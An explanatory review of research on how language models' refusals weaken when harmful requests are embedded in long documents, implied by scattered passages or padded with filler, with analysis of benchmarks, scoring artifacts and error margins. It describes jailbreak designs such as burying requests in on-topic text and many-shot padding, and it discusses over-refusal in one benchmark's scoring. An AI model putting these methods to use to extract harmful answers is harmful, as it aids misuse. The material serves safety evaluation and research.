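# Harmful requests buried in long documents and distracting inputs

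## Long inputs, refusals and how the gap is measured

Companies that release large language models train them to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or making weapons. Many models decline a harmful request that arrives alone but comply when it comes with a long document, search results or a batch of other tasks. Studies since 2024 have found this in models from most of the large developers. The studies differ on how much of the effect comes from length, and a few models refuse more often as the input grows.

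### Tokens, context windows and safety training

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several, so 1,000 tokens hold roughly 750 words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) trace the growth of context windows from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast. That is an increase from a few pages of text to about fifteen novels.

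Developers teach refusal late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. For a harmful request, the example or preferred answer is usually a refusal.

Most of the published examples of this training are short, partly because long ones are hard for people to produce. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report on models whose context window grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training, says it is impractical to have people write or grade answers to long texts because reading them is tedious. Only 0.1% of Meta's fine-tuning mix was long data, all of which was machine-written, and the preference stage used only short examples. Meta's safety data did include some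 long examples to counter one known long-input attack, and the team also tested harmful questions about long documents. Short safety data is still in use. The method in *TRACE* (2026) and the methods it is compared with all learn from the same 400 single-turn requests, and the preferred refusals have a median length of 14 words.

In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether refusal learned from short exchanges carries over to long inputs. They built 17,000 safety examples averaging 40,900 tokens, then made a second version with the same questions and answers but without the long texts. They trained models on one version or the other, adding general long-document training in both cases, and tested them on multiple-choice safety questions with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the safe response 43.2% of the time before training, 50.4% after training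 on the short version and 54.5% after training on the long one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 51.4%, 59.1% and 63.7%. The long texts helped, but more than half of the gain came without them, because the questions suited the test. Two widely used sets of short safety data raised the score by about three points at best. The multiple-choice test doesn't show what a model would write if it answered freely.

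In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest why safety training on short inputs might not be enough for long ones. In safety data, a refusal normally comes right after the request, while in a long input thousands of words may separate the two. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the training data.

### One request, two inputs

In the basic experiment, researchers pose a request alone, pose it again in a long input, and compare the responses. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark is also named *LongSafety*, write I for the instruction, C for the long context and R for the response. The short version is I → R, and the long version is (I, C) → R or (C, I) → R, depending on whether the instruction comes first or last. Because the wording of I does not change, a difference between the responses must come from the added text or from chance.

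The short-long gap is the safety rate for the request alone minus the safety rate for the same request in the long input:

gap = SR_short − SR_long

Here, the safety rate (SR) is the share of responses that a judge labels safe. A positive gap means the model behaved less safely with the long input, and all 16 models that Lu and colleagues tested had a positive gap.

Their definition can inflate the gap, because they pose each long case in both orders and count it as safe only if both responses are safe, whereas the short case gets a single response. Suppose a model answers safely 80% of the time in any condition. If its failures in the two orders were independent, SR_long would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the model would show a 16-point gap even though the document had no effect. Real failures probably overlap a good deal, which shrinks this artifact, and most of the gaps they found are larger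 than 16 points anyway. Requiring both responses to be safe is a reasonable standard for a model, since a user may put the instruction at either end, but it is less suitable for estimating how much one document weakens one response.

Comparing a model's replies to the same request with and without a document also doesn't show what causes any difference between them. Adding a document changes the length of the input, its topic, the distance between the request and the reply, and the information the model can draw on. Experimenters vary the added text and the position of the request to separate these effects.

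### Five arrangements

The operative request is the part of an input that specifies the model's task. Studies of long inputs place it in five ways, and results for one placement may not hold for another.

- The instruction stands before a document. The user states the harmful request, and the long text follows.
- The instruction stands after a document. The parts are the same, but the request is now the last thing before the reply.
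- The request stands inside the document. The user's own instruction is harmless on its face and directs the model to material that contains the harmful request in full.
- The request stands among other tasks. The input contains several jobs, and the model has to keep them apart as well as judge them.
- Scattered pieces only imply the aim. No passage states the harmful request, so the model has to combine several passages before there is anything to refuse.

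Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compare a request written out inside a text with the same aim broken into pieces. They keep the user's final question constant to isolate the effect of having to infer the aim. Hadeliya and colleagues add text before or after a task, and in one condition that text consists of other task descriptions. Huang and colleagues sort cases by whether the harm lies in the question, in part of the context or in all of it.

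Two related problems also involve long inputs. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the input with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so the added text demonstrates the bad behavior. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads for a user, who is usually the victim. In the five arrangements, by contrast, the person who supplies the input wants the harmful answer.

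### What the rates count

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Shah and colleagues identify refusals by checking the opening of each response against a list of stock phrases, while Hadeliya and colleagues have another language model decide. The safety rate is the share of responses judged safe, which can include responses that aren't refusals, such as when a model ignores a harmful question and summarizes the accompanying report instead. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills.

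Leaving aside odd replies that refuse and then help anyway, the three rates keep an order. Every refusal is safe, and no safe response fulfills the request, so

refusal rate ≤ safety rate ≤ 1 − attack success rate.

Studies draw the line between safe and unsafe responses at different points. Lu and colleagues use a judge that labels each response safe or unsafe. Fu and colleagues score responses from 1 to 5 and count only a 5, a fulfilled request, as unsafe. Their safety ratio is therefore 1 minus the attack success rate, and a response that scores 4 counts as safe. A safety figure of 60% does not describe the same behavior in both studies.

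Some measures grade the harm instead of counting cases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, start from the point that a useful harmful answer needs a model that is both willing and able to give it. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply where it would otherwise refuse.) Their score for one response is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

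where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing but empty answer. They also had people rate 1,361 responses for how far each gave the asker what a harmful request sought. Simple matching of refusal phrases put the harm 0.48 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula, with a language model supplying the ratings, was off by 0.01.

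### Why fewer refusals can mean only a little more harm

Take an invented test of 100 harmful requests. Each goes to a model twice, once alone and once with a long document.

| Response | Request alone | Request with document |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model refuses | 90 | 40 |
| It does not refuse, and the answer is harmless | 1 | 28 |
| It does not refuse, and the answer is unsafe but of no practical use | 1 | 10 |
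| It fulfills the harmful request | 8 | 22 |

The refusal rate drops from 90% to 40%, a fall of 50 points. The safety rate, which is the sum of the first two rows, drops from 91% to 68%, so the short-long gap is 23 points. The attack success rate rises from 8% to 22%, or 14 points. All three figures are correct, but a headline that used the fall in refusals would suggest more than three times as much added harm as one that used the rise in attack success.

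Splitting the attack success rate in two shows where the difference arises:

attack success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of non-refused requests that the model fulfills

The share of requests fulfilled is the share the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are useful. This is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for the requests alone and 0.60 × 0.37 = 0.22 with the document. With the document, the model refused far less often, but its answers were also far less useful. Had they stayed as useful as before, the model would have fulfilled 48 of 100 requests (0.60 × 0.80) instead of 22. A fall in refusals therefore reflects the safeguard, while a rise in fulfilled requests also depends on the model's ability.

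A model can refuse less often and still fulfil fewer harmful requests. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the input to Mistral-7B, its refusals kept falling, but the share of requests it fulfilled also fell, from 58% to 54.5%. Poor answers offer protection only as long as the model handles the input poorly. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the average loss of performance across 28 jailbreaks of various kinds was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

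The table alone does not show why so many of the answers are useless. The document may have made the task too hard, or the model may have held back without openly refusing. The 60 requests that got past refusal with the document may also be harder to answer than the 10 that got past it alone. A harmless control task helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the researchers add 100 harmless questions of similar difficulty, and the model answers 95 correctly without the document and 45 with it. It has then kept 47% of its ability, which is close to the figure for the harmful answers (37 out of 80, or 46%), so general confusion is enough to explain the useless answers. If it still answers 93 of the harmless questions correctly with the document, confusion is ruled out and one of the other explanations must account for them.

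In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how jailbreaks affect the accuracy of a model's answers. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then applied eight jailbreaks. All eight got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

A control is just as necessary when refusals go up. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano refused about 40% of harmful tasks with 200,000 tokens of random text added, against about 5% with none, but its score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%. They suspect that something other than safety training caused some of these refusals, so they question the refusal rate as a safety measure. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a larger increase with no harmful content. On questions that rest on a false premise, a Claude Haiku model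 declined to answer 0% of the time with 2,000 tokens of input and 89.6% of the time with 128,000.

Sometimes a control test rules out confusion as the explanation for a drop in safety. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 64,000-token inputs containing scattered pieces that implied a harmless aim, and the model worked out the aim in 95 to 100% of cases. When the pieces implied a harmful aim, its safety ratio was between 40% and 53%, compared with 99% when the request was stated in full.

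## Benchmarks that pose the same request with and without a long document

LongSafety tests models on the same request with and without a document, using the kinds of tasks that ordinary users bring to a model. Lu and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2025. The benchmark contains 1,543 cases across seven categories of safety issue and six types of task. Each case pairs an instruction with a document, and the documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens. Models write free-form answers.

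Documents of this length are short by current standards. They fill about 6% of Llama 3.1's 128,000-token context window, so the benchmark mostly tests models at lengths well within what their developers designed them to handle.

### The judge and the main results

With two placements of the instruction per case, the 16 models produce about 49,000 long-input responses, too many for people to read, so Lu and colleagues use a judge with three language-model components. One analyzes the risk in the case, another summarizes the context, and the third combines their outputs and labels the response safe or unsafe. The judge was right on 92% of its test set.

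A judge model that reads the whole document also has a long input, so it may have the same weakness as the models it grades. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, found that recall on unsafe content fell by about 50 points on average as inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens. If a judge missed unsafe responses mainly in the long condition, the gap between the short and long conditions would look smaller than it is.

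Only the Claude 3.5 models reached a safety rate of 55% or more when the instruction came with a long document. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 74.2% with the instruction alone to 13.4% with the document, and Claude-3.5-haiku's fell from 89.9% to 77.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from 16 points to 64. Lu and colleagues conclude that strong safety on short inputs does not necessarily carry over to long ones. They also report that longer inputs and on-topic documents made responses less safe.

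Both models came out in 2024 and are now several generations old. Their scores are evidence of how well safety training from that period held up, but current models may do much better or fail in other ways.

At least one other group has run the long-document half of LongSafety. *LOOM-Scope* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that runs 22 long-input benchmarks under common settings, because differences in settings can reverse the order of two models. The framework's documentation lists two LongSafety scores for a small Llama model, 13.4% as its own result and 11.12% as the official one. The column headings are probably swapped, since Lu and colleagues published the 13.4% figure. The documentation also labels the model Llama 3, while Lu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1. If the model is the same, the rerun came within about two points of the original. It did not repeat the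 test with the instruction alone, so it supports the low long-input score but not the size of the gap between the scores with and without a document.

### How much of the drop comes from the scoring

Part of each drop may come from the scoring, because a long case needs two safe responses and a short case needs only one. The published rates are enough to estimate how much.

If the document has no effect and failures in the two placements are independent, both responses are safe with probability p², where p is the safety rate for the instruction alone. This gives 0.742² = 55.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.899² = 80.8% for Claude-3.5-haiku.

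The scoring rule lowers the safety rate most when the two failures never fall on the same instruction. The share of unsafe cases is then twice the share of unsafe responses, and the safety rate is 2p − 1. Llama's 25.8% unsafe responses would become 51.6% unsafe cases, still far below the 86.6% that Lu and colleagues measured.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude-3.5-haiku |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety rate, instruction alone | 74.2% | 89.9% |
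| Expected from scoring alone, failures independent | 55.1% | 80.8% |
| Expected from scoring alone, failures never coincide | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Safety rate measured with the document | 13.4% | 77.7% |
| Full drop, in points | 60.8 | 12.2 |
| Drop left after the independent case, in points | 41.7 | 3.1 |

After correcting for independent failures, about two thirds of Llama's drop remains, but only a quarter of Claude's. Assuming independence probably overcorrects, because a model that answers a risky instruction unsafely in the first placement is likely to do so in the second. If the failures overlapped completely, the second response would not lower the score, and the document would account for the full drop. If the overlap is between chance and complete, the document accounts for 42 to 61 points of Llama's drop and 3 to 12 points of Claude's.

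The same arithmetic in reverse estimates how often a single long-input response was safe. If the two placements were independent and equally risky, each of Llama's responses was safe with probability √0.134, or 36.6%, 38 points below its rate for the instruction alone. For Claude-3.5-haiku the estimate is 88.1%, less than two points below its rate for the instruction alone. With 1,543 cases, chance alone can move a rate near 90% by about 1.5 points in either direction, so under these assumptions Claude's result is compatible with the document having no effect.

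The rule can also make the benchmark's headline score lower than a model's rate of safe responses in each placement. If results are independent across placements, a model that scores 55% responds safely 74% of the time in each, so it misbehaves about a quarter of the time rather than almost half.

Judge errors add to the same problem. If the judge mislabels 8% of safe responses at random, a model that never responds unsafely would score 92% on the short test and 0.92² = 84.6% on the long one, a gap of more than seven points. Squaring the measured short rate already accounts for these random errors, so they need no second correction. An accuracy of 92% does not show whether the judge errs more often toward "safe" or toward "unsafe", or whether it errs equally often on short and long cases.

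Researchers can fix this by reporting the safety rate for each placement separately, or by collecting two responses to the instruction alone and requiring both to be safe. Separate rates would also show whether most failures come from one placement, which can't be seen in the combined score.

### Which instructions the test contains

Lu and colleagues selected instructions that were likely to cause trouble. This is sensible in a benchmark, because a test that every model passes can't separate good models from bad ones. But it means that Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate of 13.4% can't be used to estimate how often the model misbehaves when people give it documents in everyday use.

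The way a benchmark selects its instructions can affect the gap between its safety rates with and without a document, as well as the rates themselves. Choosing instructions that are risky in themselves lowers both rates, but choosing ones that seem likely to go wrong when a document comes with them lowers the rate with a document more. The average gap for harmful requests in general could then be smaller than the one the benchmark reports.

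Some of the instructions are also mild. A model can respond to these safely without refusing, for instance by writing a balanced answer to a loaded question, and an unsafe response may do little damage. The overall safety rate gives such a response the same weight as one in which a model explains how to make a weapon because a report came with the question.

Lu and colleagues found some safety issues and task types harder for models than others, so the headline number also depends on the mix of tasks, even when the documents stay the same. LongSafetyBench, an earlier test, shows how large that effect can be.

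### LongSafetyBench

*LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter instead of writing free answers. It contains about 1,200 questions in ten tasks. Each question comes with a long text and, in most tasks, four possible replies that represent different kinds of behavior.

The names are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper at a workshop in August 2025 and titled it *LongSafety*, after the training data it introduced. Lu and colleagues presented an unrelated benchmark, also called LongSafety, at almost the same time. The multiple-choice test from Huang and colleagues is still called LongSafetyBench.

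The first version gives an average length of 41,889 words, and the revised version gives 41,900 tokens. The figure is probably a token count, because the lengths listed for the ten tasks average about 33,000 words per question, or roughly 44,000 tokens. Two tasks that use crime novels make up 18% of the questions but half of the text.

The abstract mentions eight models, but the results cover ten. The table below gives their average safe-response score for each task. A response is safe if the model chooses the option that Huang and colleagues rank as best.

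| What the question asks for | Average words | Option that counts as safe | Average score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| How a character in a crime novel committed a crime and can escape the law | 93,250 | Decline | 16% |
| How the victim in the novel could kill first | 93,250 | Decline or give a harmless answer | 45% |
| A reply that continues a series of harmful dialogues | 27,547 | Decline or give a harmless answer | 54% |
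| A hateful claim planted in unrelated text | 26,005 | Report the claim and object to it | 35% |
| A character's crimes, listed among good deeds | 26,650 | List the crimes only | 29% |
| A fact from a document with harmful content added | 28,919 | Answer without the harmful content | 53% |
| Advice on a legitimate goal, from a text with one bad method | 7,120 | Leave out the bad method | 59% |
| A medical exam question | 31,217 | The correct answer | 62% |
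| Reasons to hate a political topic | 4,244 | Decline or give a neutral answer | 33% |
| A harmful question with a respectable pretext | 6,883 | Decline | 45% |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the highest overall safe-response score, 62%, followed by GPT-4-turbo with 55% and Llama-3.1-70B with 50%. GLM-4-9B came last with 27%. Huang and colleagues also report a harm-awareness score, which in most tasks also counts replies that give the harmful answer with a warning. Llama-3.1-70B scored 74% on awareness, 24 points above its safe-response score.

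Eight tasks offer four options and two offer only two, so a model that picked letters at random would get a safe-response score of about 30% and an awareness score of 50%. GLM-4-9B and Mixtral-8x22B, at 27% and 30%, did no better than chance. Their scores may reflect an inability to handle the format or length and have little bearing on safety. GLM-4-9B chose the right answer to only 1% of the medical questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

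Text length does not explain the differences in score between tasks. The two crime-novel tasks use the same books and the same crimes, yet the average score is 16% on one and 45% on the other. The political questions come with the shortest texts and have the third-lowest score.

The lowest score comes from a task that asks how a murderer in a published novel carried out the crime and could avoid punishment. Whether the model should decline is debatable, since a student might ask the same question. The scoring counts a plain plot summary as unsafe and a refusal as the best reply, though many people would call that over-refusal.

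### What choosing an option can and cannot show

The format's advantages are that every model chooses between the same replies, no judge has to interpret free text, and the result is easy to reproduce. If a model regularly chooses a harmful reply over a safe one, that is also some evidence about its preferences. On the political questions, Mistral-7B chose the safe reply 17% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

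"Safe response" means different things in different tasks. In the medical task it means answering correctly, so the score measures knowledge and reading. In the task about a character's crimes, refusing is the worst option, and including good deeds in the list of crimes counts against a model just as a harmful answer does in other tasks. Llama-3.1-70B found the relevant passages in every case but separated crimes from good deeds in only 46% of them, a reading error that harms nobody.

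The gap between score and actual harm is widest on the planted-claim task. A model can give an irrelevant or invented answer, state that the document contains nothing on the subject, repeat the hateful claim, or report the claim and object to it. GPT-4-turbo did the last of these in 32% of cases. Its awareness score was 33%, so it repeated the claim without objection in only about 1%. In the remaining two thirds it missed the claim, denied that it was there or gave an unusable answer. If the safety rate counted any harmless response, GPT-4-turbo would score about 99% on this task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen2-72B show the same pattern, but Llama-3.1-70B repeated the claim in 41% of cases, even though its safe-response score, also 41%, is higher than GPT-4-turbo's 32%.

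In a small follow-up, Huang and colleagues planted either a harmless tip about San Francisco or a tip that recommended robbing a bank, and asked GPT-4-turbo about it. The model found the harmless tip but was much more likely to treat the harmful one as missing. They conclude that models tend to ignore harmful content in long texts. The result is equally consistent with GPT-4-turbo finding the harmful tip and withholding it without openly refusing. The difference matters because a model can't guard against harmful text it overlooks, and withholding the tip would mean the model had already recognized it as harmful.

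The format also handles open refusals badly. In the first version, if a model wrote a sentence instead of a letter, its reply was matched to the most similar option, or counted as the worst option if none was similar enough. A model that declined in its own words could therefore receive the lowest mark. In the revised version, Huang and colleagues take the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal outside the listed options cannot be recorded. For Claude-3.5-Sonnet, whose developer does not disclose those probabilities, they extracted the choice from a written response.

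The multiple-choice options may steer the model. Another language model, Qwen2-72B, wrote most of them to a set standard, and people then reviewed them. An option that calls the question harmful gives the model a hint it would not get from a real user. A model might choose that option and still write the harmful answer when it has to compose its own reply. A model that would normally give a careful partial answer may also have no option that matches. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the focus on multiple choice limits what the test can show about free responses.

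### Long scores without short ones

LongSafetyBench cannot be used to measure the effect of a long input, because its ten tasks never pose the same question without the long text. A model that scores 40% might have scored 40% on the questions alone, or it might have scored 90%.

Huang and colleagues compare the LongSafetyBench rankings with those on a public leaderboard of short inputs run by the company Enkrypt AI. Gemini-1.5-Pro ranks first on the leaderboard and sixth on LongSafetyBench, while Llama-3.1-70B ranks seventh on the leaderboard and third on LongSafetyBench. Across the nine models that appear in both, the rank correlation is 0.47, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. But the leaderboard uses different questions and scoring, and two short safety tests might disagree just as much.

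Fu and colleagues say LongSafetyBench reports substantial safety degradation across long-context models. Its ten tasks show low scores, which is a weaker finding than degradation. The first version's evidence of degradation comes from a preliminary experiment on one model, Llama 2 7B, which did worse on an existing set of safety questions when irrelevant text preceded them.

Truncation can also distort the revised scores. To treat all models equally, Huang and colleagues shortened every input over 32,000 tokens, roughly four in ten, to that length by removing text from the middle. In the planted-claim task, cutting a 64,000-token text in half this way deletes any claim in its middle half. The correct answer is then that the document does not contain the claim, but the scoring marks that answer as a failure.

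They also tested six small open models with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. From the lowest limit to the highest, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43.2% to 49.3%, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 48.8% to 43.7%, and the other four moved by less than two points. These changes combine two effects, since a higher limit restores missing passages and also gives the model more to read.

In the revised results, a model's score depends on the kind of case. Llama-3.1-8B chose the safe reply in 57% of cases where only the question was harmful and in 30% of cases where the whole text was harmful. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 36% and 54%, respectively. Their overall scores differ by only eight points, but a company that used them to process documents would face quite different risks with each.

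### Tests on newer models

Later studies include newer models but change the comparison. In 2026, Fu and colleagues tested 15 models on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, but their main result concerns the effect of having to infer the aim, rather than the effect of including a document. Hadeliya and colleagues come closer to a paired test. They tested GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and two other models on 176 versions of 44 agent tasks, with varying amounts of added text. In these tasks, a model uses simulated tools such as a search engine. The added text is unrelated to the task, whereas a LongSafety instruction is about the document that comes with it.

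## How refusal changes as the input gets longer

LongSafety's main comparison adds a whole document at once, so it can't show whether the first few paragraphs cause most of the drop in safety or whether the drop builds up over thousands of words. Lu and colleagues examined this with 200 cases that had documents longer than 8,000 words. They cut each document into 100-word paragraphs and had GPT-4o mini score every paragraph for relevance to the case's safety topic. They then shortened the documents by keeping only the highest-scoring paragraphs, so a 500-word version contained the top five and an 8,000-word version contained the top 80.

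The Llama-3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini instead fell sharply between no text and 500 words, then barely changed. Lu and colleagues suggest that relevance matters more than length for the GPT models, since a few on-topic paragraphs produced nearly all of the effect.

Part of that first drop may come from the scoring. LongSafety usually requires two safe responses with a document but only one without. If the length test followed this rule, the stricter requirement began exactly where the GPT models' rates fell. The size of the effect can be estimated from the full benchmark, where GPT-4o mini was safe in 64.2% of cases with the instruction alone and 37.1% with the document. If failures in the two placements were independent, the rule alone would lower the rate to 0.642² = 41.2%, which is 23 of the 27 points. For GPT-4o, which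 went from 73.7% to 40.4%, it would account for 19 of 33 points. These shares would be smaller if failures in the two placements tended to occur together. The scoring rule doesn't explain the Llama decline, because every version from 500 words upward gets two responses.

The way the researchers shortened the documents also makes the effect of length hard to isolate. Longer versions had more on-topic text in total, but their paragraphs were less relevant on average. The Llama models may have responded to the amount of on-topic text rather than to length. For the GPT models, safety rates may have stayed flat because a harmful effect of length and a helpful effect of lower average relevance canceled out. With 200 cases, a safety rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 7 points, which could hide a small trend.

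### The haystack study

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (November 2025), Shah and colleagues go further, arguing that length itself is a primary cause of lost safety, even when all the added text is harmless. They tested 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark that covers areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violation. Each request was followed by a long text on the same subject. A language model wrote this text, which was not supposed to contain the answer, so the tested model had to draw on what it already knew to fulfill the request.

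A trained classifier judged whether each response fulfilled the request. By this measure, attack success rose from 23.7% with the request alone to 58.8% with the long text for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23% to about 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It fell from 58% to 54.5% for Mistral-7B, although that model refused less often as the text grew. All four models are small or inexpensive and now several generations old.

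### What 80 requests can establish

In a test of 80 requests, a single request is worth 1.25 percentage points, so a change of a few points can rest on two or three responses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a success rate p measured on n requests, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and for the difference between two separate rates it is

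SE_difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two standard errors of 4.8 and 5.5 points combine to 7.3 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

This margin is probably too wide, because it treats the two rates as if they came from different sets of requests. Both conditions use the same 80 requests, and a model that readily fulfills a request alone is likely to fulfill it with added text too. Comparing results request by request removes much of the noise from some requests being easier than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, did this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and derived the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. Wang compared different models on the same questions, while the haystack study compares one model on two inputs, so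 the rule gives only a rough idea of the margins here.

| Model | Change in attack success, in points | 95% margin, separate samples | 95% margin, Wang's rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +35.1 | ±14.3 | ±10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +18.8 | ±14.3 | ±10.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.8 | ±13.5 | ±9.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.5 | ±15.4 | ±10.9 |

The increases for Llama and Qwen exceed both margins. The changes for Gemini and Mistral are well within them, so the true effect on either model could be zero or in the opposite direction.

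*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against margins of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because the margins rely on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. A sign test avoids this problem by taking only the requests whose outcome changed and calculating how often coin tosses would produce a split that uneven.

Gemini's rates correspond to about 18 fulfilled requests without the text and 23 with it. The strongest case for a real effect is that only five requests changed, all from unfulfilled to fulfilled. Even then, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16, which misses the usual one-in-20 standard for statistical significance. Qwen's increase from 19 fulfilled requests to 34 would miss that standard only if the text made Qwen stop fulfilling nearly all of the original 19, which is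 implausible. Llama's increase meets the standard regardless of how the individual requests changed.

Some of the published rates may be averages over many runs. Shah and colleagues ran each request 100 times for another analysis, and Mistral's 54.5% can't be a single count out of 80. Repeated runs reduce the noise from a model giving different answers to the same input, but Miller points out that they don't reduce the noise from which requests are in the test. Enough runs could show that Gemini fulfills slightly more of these 80 requests when the text is long, but not that it does so for harmful requests in general. Miller also shows that groups of related questions make the true margin of error wider than the simple formula gives, and HarmBench contains several requests in each area of misuse.

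### Why Mistral refused less without doing more harm

Mistral's 3.5-point fall in attack success is too small to need an explanation, but it is puzzling that attack success didn't rise when refusals fell. Mistral must have fulfilled a smaller share of the requests it didn't refuse. For example, if it refused 30% of the requests alone and 10% with the long text, it would have fulfilled 83% of the requests it didn't refuse in the first case (58 out of 70) and 61% in the second (54.5 out of 90).

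Shah and colleagues conclude that the long text made Mistral less able to carry out the requests, and work on harmless tasks supports this conclusion. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information from ordinary test problems at the start of the input and the question at the end, with essays in between. Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 70.6% with no essays to 35.5% with about 26,000 tokens of them.

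Llama-3.1-8B also lost ability, which this explanation doesn't account for. When asked to add up three numbers from a list, its accuracy dropped from 96% to 37% within the first 7,000 tokens. Yet the attack success rate against it rose by 35 points in the haystack study. Much of the difference between the two models is probably due to how often they fulfilled harmful requests with no added text. Mistral fulfilled 58% of them, so it can have refused at most 42%. Llama fulfilled only 23.7% and may have refused as many as 76%. Llama's refusals could therefore fall much further, and the extra answers could outweigh a drop in their quality.

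In some of its extra non-refusals, Mistral may have lost track of the request and simply discussed the text, rather than tried to comply. The check for stock refusal phrases would count such responses as non-refusals. A harmless control task would help show whether this happened.

The long text did not measurably increase the risk for Mistral, which fulfilled 54.5% of the requests with it and 58% with no jailbreak. Shah and colleagues describe the 54.5% as competitive, since two established jailbreaks reached only 41.3% and 12.5% on the same model.

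### Is length itself the cause?

The haystack results don't show that length alone reduces safety. Every extra passage also added text on the request's topic and moved the request further from the reply, and either change could have weakened refusals. In Shah and colleagues' own comparison, unrelated text affected Llama-3.1-8B much less than on-topic text did, which is evidence against length alone being the cause.

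A comparison of the haystack method with many-shot jailbreaking, which also fills the input with added text, also suggests that refusal depends on more than length. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 50% of the time and the haystack method about 29%. On Mistral, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 12.5% of the time and the haystack method 54.5%. The inputs for the two methods may have differed in length, but length alone is unlikely to make one method better on Gemini and the other better on Mistral. The content of the text evidently matters, and models differ in which content affects them.

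Llama-3.1-8B, which showed the largest effect, also wrote the added text for these experiments. A model may respond differently to text in its own style, and the study doesn't separate that from the effect of length.

There is good evidence that length alone reduces a model's ability to solve problems. Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, which contains nothing distracting, and accuracy still fell. They then hid the filler so that the model could attend only to the information and the question, with up to 30,000 hidden tokens between them. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the mathematics problems dropped from 86.1% to 66.5%, and Mistral's from 64.5% to 49.4%. When they instead put the blank space before the whole problem, which kept the distance between information and question the same, accuracy still fell by as much as 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

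These experiments included no harmful requests. Refusing may be easier than solving a problem, since a model only has to recognize what the user wants. But length may also disrupt refusal more easily than problem-solving if refusal training used mostly short inputs. Repeating the blank-space test with harmful requests would measure the effect of length on refusal separately from the effect of the surrounding text's topic.

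In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests. They filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs, ordinary prose or meaningless text. Harmless and meaningless filler often worked as well as harmful examples at getting the models to comply, and on the Llama-3.1 models it sometimes worked better. They conclude that input length is the primary factor in whether the attack succeeds.

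But most of their inputs also opened with an instruction designed to weaken refusals. In an early experiment with a neutral instruction, the models mostly refused, and attack success rose mainly near the maximum length. So the experiments with meaningless text show how length affects refusals when something else is already weakening them, a narrower finding than the conclusion suggests.

The choice of requests could also exaggerate the effect. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that the models had refused when they were given alone with the neutral instruction. This sensibly removes ambiguous requests, but it also means that attack success under that instruction starts at or near zero. A request that a model refuses nine times out of ten will usually be kept, and the model will then sometimes answer it in later runs even if length has no effect. Testing the selected requests again without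 filler would show how large this bias is. The sample is also small. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, but with 50 requests, a rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

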